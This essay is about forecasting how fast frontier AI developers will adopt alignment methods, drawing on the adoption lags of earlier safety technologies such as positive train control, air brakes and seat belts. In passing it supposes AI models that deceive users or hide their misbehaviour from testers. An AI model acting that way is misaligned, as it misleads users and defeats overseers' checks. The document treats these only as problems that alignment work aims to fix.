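# Forecasting how fast alignment methods will be adopted, using the adoption lags of past safety technologies

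## What the forecast is about and what it is used for

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, such as a training procedure or a test for hidden misbehaviour. Researchers at universities, non-profit groups and AI companies invent these methods, but a method does little good until the companies that train the most capable models use it. Safety technologies in older fields have had the same delay, often taking years or decades to go from invention to general use. The adoption lag is the time between a stated starting event (invention, publication, or proof that the technology works) and a stated level of use.

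Research funders and heads of research teams have a practical reason to ask how soon the companies that matter will use an alignment method once a team has shown that it works. One way to estimate this lag is to use the adoption times of earlier safety technologies as a guide.

### From invention to general use

One example is a switch that cuts the power when an electric kettle boils dry. Invention is when an engineer first builds a switch that works. First use is when a manufacturer first sells a kettle with the switch inside. Adoption is each manufacturer's own decision to fit the switch. One may fit it to its whole range, while another waits to see whether customers will pay for it. Penetration is the share of kettles in kitchens that have the switch at a given date, or the share of manufacturers that fit it. Those two shares can differ widely, because every manufacturer may fit the switch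 this year while most kitchens still have an old kettle without one.

These terms apply fairly well to AI. First use of an alignment method happens when a company applies it to a model that customers can use, so a trial on an unreleased research model does not count. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes similar distinctions between invention (the development of new AI methods), innovation (the development of products that use them), adoption (the decision of a person or firm to use a technology) and diffusion (the wider process by which use spreads).

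Penetration measures how far diffusion has gone, and the figure depends heavily on the unit counted. The essay cites a study that found 40% of US adults using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so its use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Similarly, a company that runs an alignment test on one of its ten models would count as a full adopter if the unit is companies, but as 10% adoption if the unit is models.

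The relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There is no official list of them, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. This roughly indicates the group's size, although a company can write such a document without being at the frontier.

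First use by one frontier developer may not be enough. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, pointed out that frontier developers now span several nations and argued that "we're only as safe as the least safe model". On that view, a funder should care about when the last frontier developer adopts a method, which could be long after the first does. Which companies are at the frontier can also change. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* finds it plausible that, if AI research is fully automated only by the end of 2035, other companies or a government project will have overtaken today's leaders by then. A forecast that far ahead has to cover adopters that may not exist yet.

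### Why the lag matters for choosing research

A method helps only if it arrives in time. Let R be the research time still needed before the method demonstrably works, L the adoption lag, and D the time until the method is needed, all in months from today. The condition is

R + L < D

Suppose a team needs 12 months to finish a method, developers take 18 months to adopt it, and the danger it guards against appears in 36 months. The method is in use after 30 months, six months before the danger appears. If developers take 30 months instead, the method comes into use at month 42, six months too late, however good the research was. For a method that already works, the remaining research time R is zero, so the method will be in use in time if the adoption lag is shorter than the time until the danger appears.

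Nobody knows D, and published estimates of it differ enormously. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on November 10, 2026 that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If a method has to be in place before then, R and L must total less than 14 months from the date of the post. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The two forecasts concern different thresholds, but much of the gap is real disagreement.

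Ord advises treating the deadline as a spread of possible dates and planning across all of them. The condition that R + L is less than D then becomes a probability. Ord gives figures from a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord read that forecast as a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. If we count from March 2026 and take the end of each term as the date of arrival, the odds for a method are as follows.

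| Research time plus adoption lag | Method in use by | Chance that it is in time |
|---|---|---|
| 34 months | January 2029 | 72% |
| 82 months | January 2033 | 37% |
| 130 months | January 2037 | 24% |

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November post, has since moved to an earlier date, so the percentages no longer represent his view, but their pattern is still useful. A shorter lag helps most when the months it saves cover the years in which the deadline is most likely to fall. Cutting the total from 82 months to 34 nearly doubles the chance of being in time, while cutting it from 130 to 82 adds only 13 percentage points.

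Some planners respond by leaving new methods out of their plans. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) assumed no major breakthroughs in most alignment techniques and planned with roughly the existing tools. This amounts to keeping only the methods whose R is close to zero.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, objects to that way of using the inequality. Research that humans don't have time to finish can still be worth starting, because future AI researchers could continue it and will need partial results to know which direction to pursue. In the terms above, R is not fixed at human speed. This seems right, but it barely addresses L. A commenter replied that a company's AI agents will pursue a line of research only if the company's leadership, or agents the leadership defers to, choose to. Others disputed this, arguing that outsiders could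 do the work with publicly available models. Even then, someone at each frontier developer has to decide to put the finished method into a model, and faster research makes that adoption lag a larger part of the total.

### The outside view

Estimates of L tend to be too short when people make them in the obvious way, by working out which team would implement the method, how much computing power it needs and who has to approve it. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They distinguished evidence about the particular case from knowledge of how similar cases turned out, and found that people rely on the former even when it is scanty and unreliable. For example, scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, an error Kahneman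 and Tversky called the planning fallacy.

Plans run late partly because several things must all go right. A building goes up on schedule only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. The same applies to a plan to adopt an alignment method. If it has six steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of running on time, the chance that all six do is only 53%.

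As a remedy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take, without trying to foresee what in particular will go wrong. This is now known as the outside view, and the past cases it draws on are the reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells a story of Kahneman's about it. Kahneman had joined a team in Israel that was writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject, and the members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert, who had not thought to use this knowledge before, recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

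The details of a case still matter, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for how much weight they should get. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward the intuitive estimate by a fraction equal to the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the correlation is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

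When the rule is applied to adoption, the argument will be about the correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past safety technologies took 120 months on average to be adopted, and that engineers at an AI company expect a new method to take 6. The rule gives about 52 months if the correlation is 0.6 and about 97 months if it is 0.2, a difference of almost four years. A forecaster has to guess the correlation unless there is a run of earlier forecasts to check against what happened.

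Planners of large construction projects regularly use the outside view. They find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. Flyvbjerg reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and that forecasts did not become more accurate over 70 years. In the summer of 2004, the UK Department for Transport and the Treasury decided to use reference classes when appraising large transport projects.

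This method suits railways better than inventions, because there are many railways and they resemble each other. Kahneman and Tversky noted that it is hard to find a reference class for when a novel product will reach the market, because past instances look so different from each other. Flyvbjerg also concedes that choosing a class is harder when a project introduces a new and unfamiliar technology. People who accept the method can therefore still disagree about which cases belong in the class. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that changing the quantity being predicted could partly solve this problem. Development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by their percentage overrun than by their cost in dollars, and adoption lags might likewise be easier to compare in some unit other than years.

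### Years or months

People hold two expectations about the adoption lag, and these lead to opposite advice. One is that uptake will take years, because it has for most safety technologies. Dobbe (2025) makes a general version of this claim in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, writing that effective and widely supported safety norms, standards and practices for new technological applications have often taken many decades to mature, but gives no figures.

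The Knight First Amendment Institute essay covers about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and reports that most still run on decades-old statistical techniques, largely for safety reasons. It also gives the example of electric dynamos, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around electricity.

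This evidence is about customers, though. Hospitals, courts and factories had to change how they worked before they benefited from a technology. When a frontier developer changes how it trains a model, everyone who uses the next version gets the change without doing anything. The essay distinguishes progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, and its case for slow spread is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. That case is compatible with developers adopting alignment methods quickly.

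The other expectation is that a developer can change a training recipe within months. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach on the assumption that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They want to be able to implement safety measures quickly if needed, so they focus on ones that fit easily into the existing machine-learning pipeline, and they doubt that some more rigorous approaches will be ready in time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method designed to fit into the existing pipeline. It adds synthetic data to the developer's existing training data, needs no new algorithm or architecture, and only marginally affects the model's general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to implement a technique with a low "safety tax", meaning that it is simple to install and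 reduces capability very little.

Both documents show that some methods could be adopted quickly, but not that they will be, since a company can choose not to use even a cheap and simple method. The history of other industries gives some reason to worry about this. The Knight essay lists races to the bottom on safety in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, and blames them on companies' ability to make others bear the consequences of poor safety until regulation stopped them. Such delays don't come from the time it takes to replace machines, so using software doesn't remove them. Gleave proposes inventing techniques so effective that using them becomes a competitive advantage. The most direct evidence of whether companies will adopt such methods is what AI developers have done with existing alignment methods.

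A rough answer would be enough for many decisions. In the earlier example, with 12 months of research to go and a deadline 36 months away, the funder only needs to know whether the lag is above or below 24 months. Adoption would come well after the deadline if the lag is typical of the slow expectation, and well before it if the lag is typical of the fast one.

Nobody appears to have published a forecast that uses the adoption lags of past technologies to estimate when AI developers will adopt an alignment method. Forecasters have published many estimates of the deadline, and project planners have a tested procedure for using reference classes, but nobody seems to have combined the two for this purpose. The Knight essay, which bases much of its argument on slow diffusion, calls for more empirical work on how long the lags are and what causes them.

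## Deciding when the interval starts and ends

Most technologies have several plausible start and end dates for measuring an adoption lag. The choice between them can change the result much more than any error in the dates. Automatic protection against train collisions took 12 years or 140 to reach all the US lines that must have it, depending on the start date. A forecaster who chooses the dates after looking at the data can get almost any lag, perhaps without noticing.

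### Possible starts and ends

The interval could start as early as the idea, but ideas rarely leave a dated record. A patent has an exact date, although inventors patent many devices that never work. A first demonstration shows that a device can work under conditions its makers chose. Evidence of benefit comes when a trial or an operating record shows that the device prevents the harm. Official recommendations are easy to find because agencies publish them, but some recommended technologies are ready to install and others barely exist.

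The interval can end at first use, which is usually easy to date because companies like to announce it, but other companies may not follow for decades. The date when half of adopters have the technology is more representative and doesn't depend on the slowest of them. A mandate also has an exact date, but that is when legislators made a decision, and the equipment may arrive years later. Near-universal use needs a threshold such as 95%, because the last few percent may never adopt the technology.

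These events don't always happen in that order. For 25 years, doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive with no evidence that it worked. If the lag is measured from evidence to first use, it is negative in a case like this. AI companies could also put an alignment method into a product before anyone publishes a convincing test of it, so a forecaster needs a rule for such cases.

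### A worked example: positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train when the driver goes too fast or passes the point where the train should stop. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the US rail safety regulator, says PTC should prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

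Automatic train stops are much older. Rudd (1924), in *Results of Train Control Test on Pennsylvania*, traced the first American one to a patent of July 13, 1880. It used a glass tube on the locomotive that struck a trip beside the track. The Pennsylvania Railroad gave it up in 1883, after an icicle in a tunnel broke the tube and stopped a passenger train. Boston's elevated railway installed automatic track trips in 1900, according to Bisset and Peterson's *Trip Stop Story, Part 1*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the federal regulator ordered 49 railways in 1922 to fit automatic stops or train control on about 5,000 miles of track, and more than 14,100 miles had them by 1947.

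Use of these systems then fell. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that implemented the later mandate, explains that the systems were expensive and passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, so the regulator and the industry allowed many to be discontinued.

On August 20, 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, after one ran past the siding where it should have waited. Four people died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, adopted its report on October 14, 1970. That report, *Penn Central Company Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970), recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration study whether it could require automatic train control where passenger trains have to meet other trains.

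After another collision, the NTSB went further on May 19, 1987, and recommended that the regulator require railways to install a system to keep trains apart. Freight railways demonstrated early versions of PTC in the late 1980s. Amtrak (2015), the national passenger operator, dates its first PTC system to 2000. In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people, and a law that took effect on October 16 required PTC by the end of 2015. The railways were going to miss that date. An act of October 29, 2015 moved the deadline to the end of 2018, and to the end of 2020 for railways that met certain conditions (Reyes, 2018). On December 29, 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that PTC was running on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

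The table gives the lag in years for each pair of dates. Where a source gives only the year, the lag is the difference between calendar years.

| Start | To first use of PTC (2000) | To mandate (October 2008) | To original deadline (December 2015) | To full required use (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US patent on an automatic stop (July 1880) | 120 | 128 | 135 | 140 |
| Federal order to fit train stops (1922) | 78 | 86 | 93 | 98 |
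| Darien collision (August 1969) | 31 | 39 | 46 | 51 |
| Recommendation to study train control (October 1970) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 50 |
| Recommendation to require it (May 1987) | 13 | 21 | 29 | 34 |
| First use of PTC (2000) | – | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Mandate (October 2008) | – | – | 7 | 12 |

The deadline column shows the forecast someone would have made by assuming the railways would meet the legal deadline. Counted from the mandate, that forecast is seven years, but the railways took twelve.

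People in the industry have argued about when the interval starts. When the NTSB (2021) closed three key recommendations on PTC, it said it had called for the technology for more than 50 years, and it listed Darien as the first accident that PTC would have prevented. Schanoes, a former operations manager at the commuter railway Metro-North, had already criticized this way of counting in *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* (2019). Schanoes pointed out that the NTSB had asked in 1970 only for a feasibility study of one function. The regulator replied that the cost ruled it out, and the NTSB accepted this and closed the recommendation. Schanoes added that satellite positioning wasn't readily available to civilians until the 1990s.

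The wording of the 1970 text supports Schanoes. It covers only points where trains meet, and applies only if the regulator gains extra legal powers. If the lag starts with an official call to require the technology, 1987 is the better start date, which shortens the lag from 50 years to 34.

The line where the trains collided shows why the definition of the technology also matters. According to Schanoes, Metro-North later installed central traffic control and automatic speed control there. By late 2020, Metro-North's parent, New York's MTA, listed the branch as running in full PTC. If any automatic control that can stop a speeding train counts, the branch had the technology before PTC arrived.

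Evidence of benefit is even harder to use as the starting point. The freight railways' early pilots worked fairly well, which gives one possible date. But the regulator reported in 1994, and again in 2004, that the safety benefits were too small to justify the cost of a mandate. If the interval starts with an official finding that the safety benefits exceed the costs, it had not started when Congress made PTC compulsory.

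The end date depends on what the forecaster counts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* reports that on September 30, 2017, PTC was running on 45% of the required miles that freight railways owned and 24% of those that passenger railways owned. PTC therefore took at least nine years from the mandate to reach half of the required mileage. A single adopter can finish much earlier. Amtrak completed PTC on its own track between Washington and Boston on December 18, 2015 (Railway Age, 2015), five years before the last railways finished. But Amtrak also owned other lines, and the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* reports that in early 2019 it had completed 85% of the route miles on its own tracks.

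The denominator, the mileage covered by the mandate, also changed. It was about 70,000 miles when the mandate became law, but railways could avoid the requirement on some lines by rerouting hazardous cargo, and the regulator later relaxed the rule. The 57,536 miles completed in 2020 were 100% of what the law then required. They were about 82% of the original mileage, assuming both figures count miles in the same way, and about 41% of the 140,810-mile US network. If a forecaster in 2008 had defined near-universal use as 95% of the lines then covered, that threshold might still not have been reached.

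### The 17 years in medicine

The best-known adoption lag is in medicine, where research supposedly takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source for this figure is Balas and Boren (2000). Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, found that this article had 2,237 citations by April 2025. They checked 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited it. Of these, 77 repeated the 17-year figure, and another 28 cited the article to support the claim that implementation takes too long.

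Balas and Boren's article gives two estimates. The first, 17 years, is the sum of other researchers' figures for separate stages between original research and practice. The second, 15.6 years, comes from their own analysis of nine clinical procedures, which measured the time from the publication of a landmark study until half of clinical practice used the finding. Thomson and colleagues divide the 15.6 years into 6.3 years for the evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, and another 9.3 years to reach practice.

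The 15.6 years appears to be an extrapolation. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and

50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6

This assumes that use starts at zero on the day of publication and rises in a straight line. Use would then reach 25% after about 8 years and 90% after about 28, so the choice of end point can change the lag by a factor of more than three. The line also fits badly with the two stages, because it puts use at 20% after 6.3 years, when the evidence has only just reached the textbooks.

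The 17-year figure has a more serious problem, because it adds up averages for separate stages, and these don't have to sum to the average for the whole process. One of the component studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and using that range makes the total 17 to 23 years. The stages can also overlap, since doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before any guideline recommends it, and adding overlapping stages counts the same years twice.

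Even when figures come from a single set of cases, the medians for each stage may not sum to the median for the whole interval. For a group of US AIDS trials, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to submitting a paper, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. Those sum to 4.8 years, but the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years.

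Other researchers have also arrived at 17 years, but they measured different intervals, so their agreement supports the number less than it seems to. Three of five advances in newborn care took 17 years to pass through four generations of citing papers. In the drug industry, 17 years was the top of a range for the time from discovery to market. The figures may agree because citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which makes longer lags hard to measure.

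By 2011, researchers had published at least 23 papers estimating delays in health research, but few of the estimates were comparable. Some covered the time from ethics approval to first publication, others from publication to a clinical guideline, and others from the first clinical tests of a drug to its approval for sale. Only Balas and Boren's ended with use in practice. A forecaster who averaged the estimates from all 23 papers would mostly be measuring how long it takes to publish papers and approve drugs.

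These differences can change decisions. One estimate of the health gains from British cardiovascular research gave a return of 9% a year with a lag of 17 years, 13% with 10 years, and 6% with 25 years.

Balas and Boren's 15.6-year figure is more useful for a reference class than their 17-year figure because it has one stated start and one stated end, even though it assumes that adoption rises in a straight line. A forecaster could compare it with the time other technologies took to go from published evidence to 50% use, whereas the 17-year figure has no comparable measure for other technologies.

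### Rules to write down first

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules before collecting any dates.

1. Choose the start to fit the decision. In the condition R + L < D, the research time R ends when the method demonstrably works, so the lag L has to begin at that moment. Counting from a patent would include some of the research twice, and counting from a mandate would leave out all the years before legislators acted.
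2. Describe the technology by what it does, in a sentence, and decide whether partial versions count. A definition that includes all four functions of PTC excludes the glass tube of 1880.
3. Name the kind of document that dates each event. If the record gives only a year, use July 1.
4. Fix the list of adopters, and the unit, as they stood at the start. Report any later arrivals separately.
5. Decide in advance how to record awkward cases. One option is to give a technology a lag of zero if people used it before the proof came, and to give one that nobody has adopted yet a minimum instead of a lag.
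6. Have two people date the same three or four cases separately, and repair the rules wherever they disagree. Then date the remaining cases without changing the rules again, however odd a result looks.

Recording a second pair of dates for every case also helps readers see how much the answer depends on the first pair. For a car safety feature, for example, two useful dates are when the first new model has it and when most cars on the road have it.

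Under these rules, PTC's lag is much shorter than 50 or 140 years. If the late-1980s demonstrations count as proof that it worked, first use took about 12 years and full use on the required lines took a little over 30. A demonstration is arguably weak proof, so a forecaster could reasonably start from Amtrak's first years of PTC service instead, as long as they make that choice before seeing the numbers and apply the same standard to every other technology.

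### A form of words for AI

A forecast about an alignment method needs the same decisions. It also has to state what proof of use it accepts, because an AI company might not publish how it trained a model, whereas railways had to report their progress to a regulator. In the wording below, M is the method and B is the misbehaviour it targets.

> How many months will pass between day 1 and day 2? Day 1 is the date of the first public document to report that M cut B by at least half in a language model, compared with the same model without M, and to describe the test fully enough for others to repeat it. M is any procedure that fits the one-sentence description attached to this question, whatever a company calls it. Day 2 is the first date by which at least half of the companies on list A have each released a model to which they applied M, and which was their most capable model on sale at the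 time. List A names the frontier developers as of day 1 and does not change afterward. A company counts from the release date of its model if a public document, from the company or from an outside evaluator with access to its records, confirms that it applied M to that model. Plans, trials on unreleased models and anonymous reports do not count. If day 2 has not come by the closing date, the answer is "more than" the number of months from day 1 to the closing date.

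The threshold of one half on day 1 is arbitrary, and it suits a training procedure better than a test. If M is a test for hidden misbehaviour, a better measure is the share of deliberately flawed models it catches. A stricter forecaster could also set day 1 as the day a second team reproduces the result. That would shorten L and lengthen R by the same amount, so the date the method comes into use would not change.

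The right threshold for day 2 depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about the least careful developer should replace "at least half" with "all", and someone who only wants to know whether a method is practical can ask about the first company. Asking all three versions takes little extra work, since they can be answered from the same documents.

Counting from the model's release date gives the right date even when a company discloses its methods late. But a company that never discloses them looks the same as one that never used the method, so the measured lag will tend to be too long. The error will probably be largest for the most secretive companies.

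## Choosing comparable cases

After setting rules for dating a lag, a forecaster has to choose which past technologies to collect lags from. For example, a training procedure that makes a model less likely to deceive its users is a safety technology, like a railway brake or a seat belt. It is also a piece of software, a change to a production process, and an expense that may bring in no extra revenue. Each description leads to a different list of past cases, and the typical lag could be months on one list and decades on another.

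### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rates for 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners all differ, and the statistics alone don't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Counting only people who share all three traits seems better, but that group is much smaller, and adding more traits eventually leaves only the customer.

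Hans Reichenbach, who understood probabilities as frequencies, described the reference class problem in 1949. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that other interpretations of probability face versions of it as well, including the view that probability is a personal degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the forecast a judgment.

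Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who estimates many probabilities at once, but can't solve it for a single one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that the problem is real. An insurer could accept that view, because thousands of later deaths will show which mortality table predicts best. But someone forecasting the adoption of one new alignment method will have only one outcome to check the forecast against, possibly years later.

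Lawyers also have to choose comparable cases when they argue from precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any case is like and unlike any other in an infinite number of ways, so lawyers have to decide which similarities matter. Making that decision for adoption lags requires some theory of why certain technologies spread slowly.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, complained that people used "outside view" to mean at least eight different things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to surveys of experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all, and objected that the rest benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He described analogy as "like a reference class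 but with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the similarities weak. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own predictions.

A list of a dozen safety technologies is a set of analogies by Kokotajlo's standard. The railways and bridges in Flyvbjerg's reference classes resemble each other far more than a brake resembles a language model, so a forecast based on the safety technologies deserves much less confidence than a forecast of a bridge's cost.

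### Comparing cases by a fixed procedure

People who reason from analogies tend to find one that supports their view and then stop looking. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose officials relied on a single comparison, the British port of Milford Haven, when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

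Green and Armstrong tested a more disciplined procedure. They gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts picked an outcome. Others first listed similar conflicts, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes its own outcome most resembled. Green and Armstrong then applied a fixed rule, using the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

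The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. The structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though only 23 forecasts met that description. In the 22 cases where experts overrode their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, compared with 45% if they had followed the rule.

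These results are only loosely relevant to adoption lags. The test covered eight situations, had experts choose among a few outcomes instead of estimating a length of time, and did not assign them to methods at random. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, 45% of forecasts from structured analogies were correct, compared with 62% when people acted out the conflict. The nearest evidence on timing is an earlier experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, in which 123 people estimated how long they would need for a computer assignment. People who first recalled similar situations were less over-optimistic and twice as likely to finish before their own estimate.

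*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that forecasting by analogy predicted film revenues better than regression models did. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) explains the method. Ordinary moviegoers read a brief summary of each of 19 new films, covering features such as the plot and the stars, and rated how similar it was to earlier films. The forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by similarity. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression.

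The same calculation works for adoption lags. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarity ratings of the past cases, and L₁, L₂ and so on are their lags, then

forecast lag = (s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Green and Armstrong disagree with Lovallo and colleagues about how many cases to use. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all of an expert's analogies, and each gave 39% or 40% accuracy, below the 46% from the closest analogy alone. In a second test, on private-equity investments, Lovallo and colleagues found that a whole class of analogies beat a few familiar ones. They may disagree because they were predicting different kinds of outcome. When a forecaster averages several revenues, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a forecaster can't usefully average a strike and a settlement. Adoption lags are numbers that can be averaged, which favours using several cases.

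Few people consider several comparable cases unprompted. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue and had never used more than two.

Courtney and colleagues warn that people naturally fixate on whichever analogy best supports what they already want to do. Similarly, a rater who expects AI companies to move quickly may find reasons to call a technology dissimilar if they know it took 40 years to spread. One precaution is to give raters a description of each technology with the dates removed.

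### What makes a case comparable

The raters need a list of features that are likely to change the adoption lag, because hardly anyone has as good a sense of which safety technologies spread in similar ways as moviegoers have of which films are similar.

How fast a safety measure spreads depends partly on who decides to adopt it. A company that builds a measure into its product adopts it for all its customers, as a developer does when it changes its training procedure, while a measure that each doctor or driver must choose to use spreads one person at a time. The number of companies that must act together also matters, because each may wait for the others. A developer can change how it trains its models without consulting its rivals, but a common standard for testing models would need several developers to agree.

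Cost also affects how fast companies adopt a safety measure. A company is more willing to pay for one if it would otherwise suffer the harm itself or lose customers over it. A developer spends computing power and staff time on an alignment method, but much of the harm from a severe failure could fall on people who aren't its customers. A measure that also improves the product can spread for reasons unrelated to safety, so its lag is a poor guide to how fast companies adopt a measure that only costs them money.

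Adding equipment to units already in service usually takes longer than building it into new ones. Railroads had to install positive train control on tens of thousands of miles of existing track. A developer can use an alignment method in its next model, although copies of older models that people have downloaded don't change.

Visible failures put pressure on companies to act. A train wreck makes the news, and investigators can work out whether a given device would have prevented it. A model that hides its misbehaviour may leave no such evidence. A law can also force reluctant companies to act, but only where a government has authority over them, and frontier developers are now spread across several countries.

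Forecasters should use these features to choose cases, regardless of what happened to the technology, because leaving out inventions that nobody adopted makes lags look too short.

### The air brake

The railway air brake is a useful test of these criteria because the same invention had two kinds of adopter. George Westinghouse patented his first version in 1869. In the later, automatic version, compressed air in a pipe along the length of the train held the brakes off. When the engineer released the air, or the train broke in two and the air escaped, the brakes came on in every car.

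Railroads in the United States quickly put air brakes on passenger trains. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, writes that the switch was virtually complete by 1877, eight years after the patent. No reliable count exists before 1888, so Usselman relied on a statement by the Massachusetts railway commissioners and on trade journals, which by then were discussing maintenance. The date is less certain if only the automatic version counts. According to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, only 7,224 American cars had that version by 1880. In 1889, 23,540 of the 25,665 passenger cars had it, or 92%.

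In the same year fewer than 8% of freight cars had it. Freight cars crossed the country in the trains of many different companies, and the air pipe had to run unbroken from the locomotive, so a railway gained little from fitting brakes to its own cars when they ran behind another company's cars that had no pipe. Passenger service didn't have this problem. Usselman found that most railways fitted freight brakes only after developing ways to coordinate technical changes across the industry. Several western railways moved earlier. They had common owners, which made joint action easier, but they also had to cross mountains.

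The Master Car Builders' Association, which set technical standards for the railway industry, organized brake trials in 1886 and 1887. The trials showed that on a long freight train the air drained only from the front of the brake pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones. Westinghouse had a faster-acting brake by late 1887. Congress required power brakes in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which the railways opposed. Many railways asked for an extension, saying that the depression of the 1890s had kept them from buying brakes. Linda Hall Library puts the grace period at seven years, or until 1900.

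Passenger and freight trains differed in cost and in who was at risk, as well as in the need for coordination, so comparing how fast they adopted the air brake doesn't isolate the effect of coordination. In 1889 there were about 40 freight cars for every passenger car, so the total cost of equipping freight cars was far higher. Cost had already led railways to fit a safer coupler, patented by Ezra Miller in 1863, to passenger trains but not to freight trains. Public concern about passenger accidents came before the air brake, while concern about freight trains, where brakemen ran the risks, seems to have grown only after the brake existed.

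The economic historian Albert Fishlow argued instead that air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails did, so the railways may have been rational to delay. Usselman accepts that this may be correct in hindsight but replies that managers at the time did not fully understand the economic effects. A forecaster who follows Fishlow would choose comparable cases by how much the technology improved performance, while one who follows Usselman would give more weight to how many companies had to agree.

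The fault that the trials exposed also shortens the freight lag if the lag is counted from when a technology demonstrably works. The lag then starts in 1887 instead of 1869 and lasts 13 years instead of 31 when counted to 1900. The other 18 years count as research time.

### Seat belts

Seat belts, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses, resemble the AI case in other ways. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. The US government required belts in all new cars in 1968, after nearly a decade of fact-finding, debate and opposition from car makers. Even in 1984, 65% of Americans opposed compulsory seat belt laws, according to a Washington Post poll.

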